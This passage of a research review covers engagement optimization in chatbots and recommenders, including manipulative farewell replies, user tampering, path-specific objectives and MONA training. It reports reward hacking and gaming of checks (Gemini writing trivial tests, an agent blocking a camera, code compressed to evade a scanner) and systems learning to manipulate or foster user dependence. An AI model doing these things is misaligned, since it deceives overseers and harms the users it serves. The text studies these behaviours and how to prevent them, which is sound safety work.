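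In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged at about 57, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative answers, but not why they spent more time, which suggests short bursts of protest. One participant told the chatbot that it was going to stop existing. Politeness also played a part. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, many of them gently, as if the chatbot might be hurt.

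The experiments were partly artificial. Participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and the extra time came at the end of a paid session. The researchers measured how long participants stayed but not whether they came back.

The last column of the table, intention to quit, is the closest measure of retention. A company that selected for session length would keep all five manipulative answers. If people acted on their stated intentions, selecting for retention would remove the grabbing, the neediness and the demands, because these make users want to quit. But the hook did not raise the intention to quit at all. Selecting for retention may therefore remove the manipulation that users resent and leave the kind they don't mind or don't notice, much as selecting for thumbs-up ratings leaves flattery in place.

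### Romance and very long conversations

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but the evidence on months of heavy use comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 people, 391,562 messages in all. These people had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's, and their conversations showed signs of delusion. Most of the chats whose model was known were with GPT-4o, a general assistant rather than a companion app.

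The researchers had a language model label each message for 28 features, such as a claim that the chatbot was sentient. They then estimated how much longer the conversation lasted after a message with each feature, adjusting for how far along it already was. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user that their ideas had grand significance.

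These correlations don't show that romance makes conversations longer. People who already plan to talk for a long time may be more inclined to get romantic. The sample is also small and consists entirely of people who came to harm, so it can't show how romance affects conversations that go well. The automatic labels agreed with the human majority only 78 percent of the time.

However, when a company trains on conversation length, a correlation can be enough to affect the chatbot's replies. A reward model like Chai's learns to predict from the text whether the user will keep talking. If romantic messages tend to come before long conversations in its data, it will score romantic replies highly, whatever the reason for the pattern. Best-of-N selection will then show users more of them. Meta's reward model learned to use the word "bye" as a signal in the same way.

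Users and chatbots also tended to follow each other's lead. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely than usual to reciprocate in its next few messages, and to claim or imply that it was sentient. They suspect that such exchanges may have encouraged excessive use, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to produce them for that purpose.

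### Whether heavy use goes with dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports on a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that compared people's use of ChatGPT with measures of dependence. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the trial. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

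People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, after adjusting for their dependence at the start. They were also lonelier, socialized less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use. Most participants stayed near the required five minutes a day, and average dependence was low, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The significant increases were concentrated among the heaviest users.

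The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use, so the trial can't show that more time caused the dependence. Loneliness or a hard month could have led to both. People who socialized less at the start did use the chatbot slightly more later. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

People randomly assigned the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text, so a company selecting for time would choose the voice. Yet at the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those with text. Adjusting for time weakens this comparison because the version affected how long people talked, so the adjustment partly undoes the random assignment. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the version people use longest necessarily makes them most dependent.

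Fang and colleagues also found that, at the same amount of use, people assigned personal topics showed less dependence than those who chose their own. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. People can apparently come to depend on a chatbot without ever discussing their feelings with it.

The companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, adds a survey of 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, comparing ordinary users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The differences were small. Power users were a little more likely to expect to be upset if ChatGPT changed. They were also a little more likely to call it a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

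People's use of the chatbot differed more. In a subset of about 400 English-speaking respondents, ChatGPT used pet names in 11 percent of conversations with those who strongly agreed that it was a friend, and in less than 1 percent with those who strongly disagreed. Phang and colleagues also found that a small group of users accounted for most of the emotional conversations. This group would barely affect an average across all users.

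None of this tests retention directly, because the researchers asked participants to come back every day and paid them $100 for finishing. Everyone who finished would have looked well retained, whether or not they had become dependent. More than 1,500 others signed up but did not complete the study. If some of them left because they didn't particularly want to keep talking to a chatbot, the trial lost the people who would have made the most useful comparison.

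### Wanting more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied the chatbot's warmth directly. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait here was how much the chatbot sought a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user's life. They added or subtracted the vector in different amounts to make five versions of Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very warm.

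The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

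Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, a measure of "separation distress." It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

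Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by checking whether each participant's ratings and separation distress rose or fell. In 23 percent of participants, distress rose while liking fell, which they call a signal of dependency forming.

That figure shouldn't be taken as the share of users who become dependent. The method sorts people into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, so small random changes will put some people into the worrying group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When emotional conversation was added to a relationship-seeking chatbot, it was one more person for every 11.

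Sadness at the end of a conversation is also not enough to show dependence, which requires harm to the user's life or abilities. Kirk and colleagues see differences from addiction too. Larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, but the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. Severe addiction continues despite serious damage, whereas most of these participants gained nothing and lost some time. The researchers think displacement may be a better description, meaning that the chatbot took up hours that users could have spent on something healthier. They studied the general population, though, so their results don't rule out worse outcomes for vulnerable people.

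The trial shows how ratings and retention could both favour the same chatbot for different reasons. The warm versions are most appealing in the first conversation, so ratings taken then favour them. If wanting brings people back, retention would keep favouring those versions after the appeal has faded. A moderately warm setting produced the most attachment, and chatbots released in 2025 were already fairly close to that setting.

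### Usefulness or compulsion

Chai's results lend some support to OpenAI's view that return visits are a sign of usefulness. The reward model that avoided rejected replies brought many more people back but barely lengthened their conversations, as one would expect if users return to a product that serves them well. The farewell experiments also partly support this view, since people said they would abandon an app that grabbed or guilt-tripped them.

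The model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan is consistent with both findings because its users decide deliberately whether to visit but stay too long on impulse. On this view, OpenAI is right to trust return visits more than time spent, as long as users are still visiting deliberately.

The disagreement is therefore about people who no longer return to a chatbot because they enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the pull of a chatbot can grow while enjoyment shrinks. They don't show how often that pull is why people return, because the participants, like those in OpenAI's study, had agreed in advance to keep using the chatbot.

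Even if few users wish they could stop using a chatbot, helping them quit counts against a retention target. Imagine that 300 of a chatbot's 1,000 new users are active on day 30, and that 30 of the 300 wish they could stop. The company makes a change that helps 20 of those 30 quit and improves the answers enough to keep 10 people who would otherwise have left. Everyone affected is better off, but retention falls from 300 users to 290. A company that ships whichever version retains the most people would reject the change.

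OpenAI could reply that it also asks whether people accomplished what they came for. That question is easier to apply to someone who needs help with a tax form than to someone who came for company. It also treats the user's wants as fixed, but Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot can change them. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people were about 6 points out of 100 more interested in having an AI companion in the future than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one. A single conversation had no such effect. The chatbot may therefore have created some of the demand that brings users back, and a retention metric rewards creating that demand as much as meeting a need the user already had.

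## Objectives that give no credit for changing the user

A recommender system, a program that chooses posts and videos for a feed, can earn more clicks by learning a person's tastes or by shifting those tastes towards something easier to satisfy. Several research groups proposed training objectives that reward learning the tastes but not shifting them. Most of these objectives change what counts as reward, so they don't depend on a short horizon.

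### Recommenders that change their users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) presents a small simulation of the problem. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking either of the others. Posts from the opposing side make a partisan user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75 percent chance. This is the simulation's only rule for how users change, and it is a crude version of findings from research on social media.

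Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five types of user with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned a three-stage routine. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it tried out left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to the user, who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist user, whom the rule didn't affect. It also followed the routine with types of user it hadn't been trained on.

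A right-wing post initially gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average from the strong-left user than a left-wing one. If 15 left-wing posts follow, showing it still increases expected total clicks when it raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 0.02. With a discount factor of 0, the later clicks wouldn't count, so there would be no reward for provoking the user.

The manipulation earned the recommender little extra reward. A simple alternative, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then only posts from the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, it kept converging on the manipulative routine.

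Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a less dramatic kind of change, in which users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Some tastes make users more predictable, so a recommender gets more engagement from people who have them. A recommender with a long horizon scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that optimized only for the current step. The long-horizon recommender moved users who had started with similar tastes far from those tastes and into one small region of the range of possible tastes.

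The short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. Its objective gave no credit for changing those tastes, but the posts that did best at each step still changed what users wanted next.

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules under which manipulation increased reward. The results show that systems can learn such rules through training, but not how strongly real feeds or chatbots change people.

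### Tracing the route from action to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for this kind of incentive before training anything. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One variable is the system's decision, at least one is its reward, and the others describe the rest of the situation. In their example, the decision is which posts to show and the reward is the number of clicks. Two routes connect them:

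- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's opinions → clicks

The first route exists because people click on what interests them. The second exists because posts can change what interests them.

A system has a control incentive over a variable if its reward depends on how its decision affects that variable, apart from the decision's other effects. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's opinions after seeing the posts are on such a chain, but the user's original opinions are not, because the system's decision can't affect them.

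The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. A control incentive also does not imply a plan. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons behind a policy, from control incentives, which concern what an optimal policy could gain.

To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model to predict what the original user would click, then rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The recommender still earns reward for posts that the original user would have liked.

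This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly fit such models to past user data, which can bring the problem back. Suppose angry headlines got many clicks in the logs because earlier headlines had made readers angry. A model fitted to those logs will give angry headlines high scores, and a recommender trained on the scores will favour them. The recommender can't alter the scores by changing today's user, but its behaviour still depends on how the feed changes people. The original diagram is the same whether or not the model has this flaw, so it can't show on its own that the system is safe.

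A frozen copy of Chai's reward model would have the same weakness, because earlier replies had already influenced many of the users in its logs.

A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own and clicks on the few political posts they see. A recommender that relies on the old model would keep showing them very few.

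Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a more troubling case, in which a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie at first endorses unhealthy thought patterns, a chatbot trained to satisfy those initial preferences may encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

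### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the frozen model into a more general method. They first identify the "delicate" part of the situation, which is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Their example is political beliefs, which designers may have no acceptable way to rank. For a chatbot, the delicate variable could be the user's attachment or their confidence in their own judgement.

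Training then scores each possible action in four steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as the one a trusted older system would take.
2. Estimate how the delicate variable would develop after the default.
3. Predict what would follow the action under consideration, but give the delicate variable its values from step 2.
4. Use the resulting total as the action's score.

If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate variable, the score is

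U(a, Z_ā),

the total reward when everything except Z responds to a, while Z behaves as it would have after ā. The action can still earn credit for its effects many steps later, as long as those effects don't pass through Z.

Suppose the delicate variable is the user's inclination to return, and users return with probability 0.5 after a neutral default. The objective uses that probability for both the "finish" and "hook" styles, so each is worth r / (1 − 0.5γ). At a discount of 0.9, finishing is worth 1.64 and hooking 1.45, so hooking loses its advantage even though later sessions still count. Under ordinary training at the same discount, hooking was worth 2.86.

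Flattery still scores higher in the second version of the example, 1.64 to 1.45, so a path-specific objective does not prevent it any more than a short horizon does.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. If the objective treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed at "on the path", the short route appears blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long one.

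However, if the person falls in for some other reason, or because the agent pushes them by accident, the agent takes the short route. When one in ten of its actions was random, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43 because it exploited its own accidents. A chatbot trained this way would get no reward for making a user attached, but could still learn to take advantage of a user who was already attached.

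### What the causal model must contain

The method requires the designer to estimate how a user would behave after receiving the hook if their attachment had developed as though they hadn't received it. Experiments alone generally can't provide this estimate for effects lasting more than one step, because nobody can observe the same person in both conditions at once. The designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions about how the variables are related.

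The best approximation that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest is to simulate the default policy in full. An easier one is to write a rule for how the delicate variable tends to change on its own. The simplest is to hold the variable at its present value, which is equivalent to the frozen preference model.

They tested all three approximations on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15 percent to training time. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them more because those recommendations kept returning to the same topics.

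Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable, though they can show that one isn't by finding ordinary behaviour that damages it.

Their experiment protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the platform. They assumed that a recommender may legitimately build loyalty through good service, and they counted it as a success that loyalty changed about as fast as before. That choice needs more thought when the concern is dependence. If the designer leaves return visits out of the delicate part, the hook is worth 2.86 again, but including them also denies the chatbot credit for loyalty earned through good service. It would be better to treat attachment as delicate and usefulness as ordinary,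 but that requires a model that distinguishes these two reasons for coming back.

### Penalizing change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measure how much a recommender changes its users' preferences and penalize some of that change. They use two standards of acceptable change: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed while seeing random recommendations, which they call "natural preference shifts".

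The training objective adds up three scores for each item the user chooses, one based on the user's current preferences and one based on each of the two standards. A feed that people enjoy only because it has changed them gets a high score on the first and low scores on the other two.

| Value of the user's choices | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon with penalty | Long horizon with penalty |
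|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Adding a penalty moved the long-horizon system from the worst total to the best. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent, but people chose items that suited their original tastes far better.

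The long horizon probably helped because avoiding a change takes foresight. A recommender trained only on the current step gets no penalty for a post that shifts the user's tastes later. The same would be true of a chatbot trained one reply at a time, since attachment grows over weeks. A penalty could work with short-horizon training only if it included a forecast of the later change.

The penalty also depends on a model of how people's preferences change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained one on 7,500 simulated sequences of recommendations and choices. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the total for the one that did the most to change its users, which is a serious fault in a safety check. For that recommender, which was trained inside the learned model with a long horizon and no penalty, it estimated 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalized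 version, it estimated 15.15 when the true figure was 15.52.

Their method also assumes a known relationship between preferences and choices. Because the list of acceptable changes is incomplete, it can penalize good ones. A chatbot that made a lonely user more interested in meeting people would be penalized unless the baseline included that change. A path-specific objective would neither reward nor punish the chatbot for it.

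### How an outer loop restores the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a learner with a discount factor of 0 really ignores the future. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, for instance by altering its users' interests or driving some users away. An incentive for such a change is "hidden" if the change would improve performance but the training method doesn't lead the learner to cause it.

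One of their tests is a repeated choice between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step, so always cooperating earns more per step (0) than always defecting (−0.5). A learner that maximizes only its score on the current step should still defect every time. Cooperating here is like the hook, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

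Learners with a discount of 0 passed when trained by a simple method. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, even though each still had a discount of 0.

The outer loop compared the learners' latest rewards, which were higher for learners that had cooperated a step earlier, so it gave credit for the past actions that the inner training ignored. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common.

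A learner can also fail without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 continued to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, or defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. It therefore credited its current action with a benefit that the previous one had produced.

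Something similar could happen with chatbot ratings. If a chatbot is warm in every session, its warmth last month will have won over many of the people rating its warmth today. The current reward would then reflect some of that earlier effect, even with a discount factor of 0.

Krueger and colleagues also built the recommender simulation that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later adapted. Adding the outer loop made recommendations accurate sooner, but it changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the platform. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

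### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner sacrifices immediate reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although it stayed as high as 20 percent in one setting with ten learners.

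Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried swapping in their recommender simulation, and it did not work well. It slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and the drift ended up greater than without it.

For a chatbot, swapping would mean giving each user a different candidate version at every session, so that no version got credit for the return visits it prompted. Chai's retention test instead kept each user on one version for a month. Swapping would be unpleasant for people who want a consistent companion, and it would do nothing about habits that all the candidates share.

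### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | What it removes | What it must know | Change as a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model of the user | Reward for changing the user's preferences | What the original user would choose, free of earlier influence | Still possible, and the model becomes outdated |
| Path-specific objective | Reward that passes through the delicate variable | Which variable is delicate, how it develops by default and how everything else responds | Still possible if the variable is unstable |
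| Preference-shift penalty | Some or all of the gain from moving users beyond a baseline | Users' preferences, how they change and which changes are acceptable | Smaller, but good changes may also incur the penalty |
| Context swapping | A learner's advantage from having changed its own users | No causal model, but enough similar users or environments to swap | Still possible, and greater in one recommender test |

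Even with better causal models, designers would still have to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a recommender showed him some. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100. If the system judges each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him increases the total reward over any horizon longer than two steps. Judging by his initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule leads the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

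They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences to satisfy. Each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that its best action in many situations was to do nothing.

### Chatbots in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a chatbot trained with a path-specific objective. The closest work on language models is MONA, whose main theorem uses the control-incentive test of Everitt and colleagues.

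Some of the parts needed for a path-specific objective now exist, though their developers built them for other purposes. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) presents a simulator that updates an explicit mental state for the user at every turn, writes the user's next message, and then generates a reply with access to that state. The chatbot trained on these dialogues sees only the conversation. A path-specific objective needs a similar simulator that can also replay a conversation with the user's attachment held at its default. The simulated attachment would have to resemble real people's, which is much harder to check.

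*Mind2Dialogue* aims to make chatbots more responsive to users. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) goes further, describing a system that chooses replies partly by how they are likely to change the user's motivation. The system correctly predicted the user's next motivational state 61 percent of the time in the opening turns and 76 percent after the tenth. A developer could use such predictions to remove the credit a chatbot gets for changing the user, or to make it change the user more effectively. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns that personalized systems might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially valuable directions while appearing to serve them.

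Removing the incentive to change users may not be enough if chatbots easily change people by accident. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied discussions between 266 people and a chatbot on 50 controversial topics. The people's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's stated positions shifted more, narrowing the gap between them. Opinions on such topics may be fairly stable, at least over one discussion.

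Attachment looks less stable than political opinions. It grew in the month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, although the researchers had not trained the chatbot to create it. A path-specific objective would therefore probably protect users' political opinions better than it would prevent dependence.

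## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes the credit for everything that happens after the current step, so the designer doesn't need to know how users change. A path-specific objective removes the credit for only one kind of influence, but the designer needs a causal model of the user to apply it. MONA also removes the credit for useful foresight, such as setting a hard exercise today that helps the user next week. An overseer has to restore that credit by judging each step before its effects are known.

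### The objective

Let R₁ be the reward for the current step and γ the discount factor, as before. Ordinary, myopic and MONA training differ in the total that the current action should maximize, on average:

| Training | Total to maximize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … |
| Myopic | R₁ |
| MONA | R₁ + A₁ |

A₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Farquhar and colleagues allow it to come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, as long as it doesn't depend on the action's observed results. Students may rate a grammar drill poorly, which lowers R₁, while an overseer who expects the drill to help them next week raises A₁. Neither number changes if the students do later improve.

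MONA requires only a small change to existing training code. Farquhar and colleagues record whole episodes as usual, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the ordinary update on those steps. They also note that the recommender Everitt and colleagues proposed, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones, is a special case of MONA in which the click-prediction model acts as the overseer and the environment provides no reward.

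### Which incentives disappear

Farquhar and colleagues prove which variables a system has an incentive to control under ordinary training and under MONA. They use a test from Everitt and colleagues, in which the system has an incentive to control any variable that lies on a chain of causal arrows from its action to a reward. In ordinary training, the action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and every situation affects a reward. The system therefore has an incentive to control all the later situations and rewards. Under MONA, the later rewards still occur but don't count towards the current action, so the chains through later steps never reach a reward that counts.

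A MONA system therefore has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the current reward and the current approval. If each step is one reply, the chatbot has an incentive to affect how the user rates that reply and what the overseer thinks of it, but no incentive to affect the user's mood tomorrow or whether they open the app on day 30.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining incentive to influence the overseer is a weakness. A chatbot could learn to add a line encouraging the user to see friends to every flattering reply, because overseers approve of such lines. But training would not reward a reply for making the overseer easier to fool next week.

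The method's main attraction is that the overseer can prevent a multi-step hack without recognizing it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers it can make money by sending out malicious software, and a scanner that penalizes the agent when it catches the code. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless doing so makes the step look better to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

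A company that penalized clingy farewells while still training on retention would run a similar risk. The chatbot could switch to the curiosity hook, which in the farewell experiments kept people chatting longest without making them want to quit.

The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model given a "character" by its developers may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. A companion app whose instructions describe a character who misses the user could keep asking people to come back, regardless of the training horizon.

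### The worked example with an overseer

In the second version of the worked example, users rate flattery higher than the sober answer and are more likely to return after it (probability 0.8 instead of 0.5), so flattery wins at every discount. Now suppose an overseer reads each session and gives the sober answer an approval of +0.1, because it should help the would-be trader, and the flattery −0.2, because it encourages a reckless plan.

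| | Sober answer | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Overseer's approval | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Score under MONA | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Value of the same rewards at a discount of 0.9 | 1.64 | 2.50 |

The sober answer now wins by 0.9 to 0.7, and nobody had to observe whether the user came back.

Approval would not be enough without the short horizon. If the company adds the same approvals but keeps counting later sessions at a discount factor of 0.9, flattery still scores higher, at 2.50 to 1.64, because its extra sessions outweigh the penalty in each one. To reverse that, the overseer would have to lower the approval for flattery below about −0.44. That figure depends on how strongly flattery brings people back, which the overseer doesn't know. Under MONA, the two approvals only have to differ by more than 0.1, the amount by which users prefer flattery.

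The overseer's approval also has to reflect what is good for the user, which may differ from how the user will rate later sessions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval equals the later reward that strategy would earn. They offer this as evidence that short-horizon training can produce capable systems. In the example, though, the later reward consists of users' later ratings, so if the overseer forecast it perfectly, flattery would again score higher, by 3.21 to 2.25 at a discount factor of 0.9.

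### Tests on code and in a gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in settings they built to make multi-step reward hacking easy to study. In each setting, they used the same rewards for each step in ordinary training and MONA, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. This score acted as the approval, since tests are useful only for the program that follows. The program's main reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers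 trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing trivial tests, typically the same one ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Models trained this way earned high rewards but did badly on reliable tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. On the sorting problem, the MONA model called Python's sorting function.

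Models trained with either method tried writing trivial tests. In the first step, a trivial test could score as well as a demanding one. Ordinary training also gave trivial tests credit for the program's success in the second step, so the model had a reason to prefer them. MONA removed that incentive by not passing this credit back, so the scorer didn't have to notice that the tests were too easy.

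Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this artificial set-up subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

In a task about loan applications, ordinary training also led to a hidden form of reward hacking that MONA avoided. Another experiment, in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the longer episodes and to having two models learning at once.

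The camera task uses a much simpler agent but more steps. The agent has up to 50 moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. To determine approval, the researchers calculated how well an agent following the intended strategy would do from each position.

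*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from data DeepMind released for a neural-network version of this task. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. MONA ended with no reward hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent of cases. These runs assumed perfect approval, which Heath later relaxes.

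Farquhar and colleagues also began one test with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is encouraging for chatbots because low approval could train out a habit such as cliffhanger endings, which a discount of 0 alone may leave in place.

### Whether the results carry over to chatbot users

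None of these tasks involves a user who could become dependent, so applying the results to chatbots is an inference. Heath considers a short horizon well suited to recommendation systems that gradually shift their users' preferences, but leaves them to future work. Heath sees the main difficulty as building an approval signal that measures real value to the user instead of engagement.

The inference is strongest for the hook, an unresolved ending that, like the trivial tests, earns reward only through what comes later. Without credit for that later reward, the model has no reason to learn it. The inference is weaker for warmth and flattery, because users enjoy them at once and training that counts only the current rating could still favour them.

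Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't understand, not to prevent user dependence. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, arguing that developers could still notice reward hacking in those systems and correct the reward. That argument doesn't fit dependence well, because a company may see the rise in retention as a success and not as something to correct.

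Developers who train on ratings of single replies already use the method's short horizon and would only need to add the overseer's forecast. The short horizon matters more when developers train on whole conversations, or on long tasks in which the model acts many times before anyone judges the result.

### Letting a few later steps count

A designer can choose something between MONA and ordinary training by counting the next M steps and no more. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. With M at 2, the total to maximize is

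R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + A₄.

The overseer's approval takes over where the counted rewards stop.

Discounting also reduces the weight of distant rewards, but never to zero. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward fifty steps away still counts for about half a percent of its value, so a big enough reward for retention could shape the current reply. With M at 10, that reward does not count, while rewards in the ten steps after the current one can count in full.

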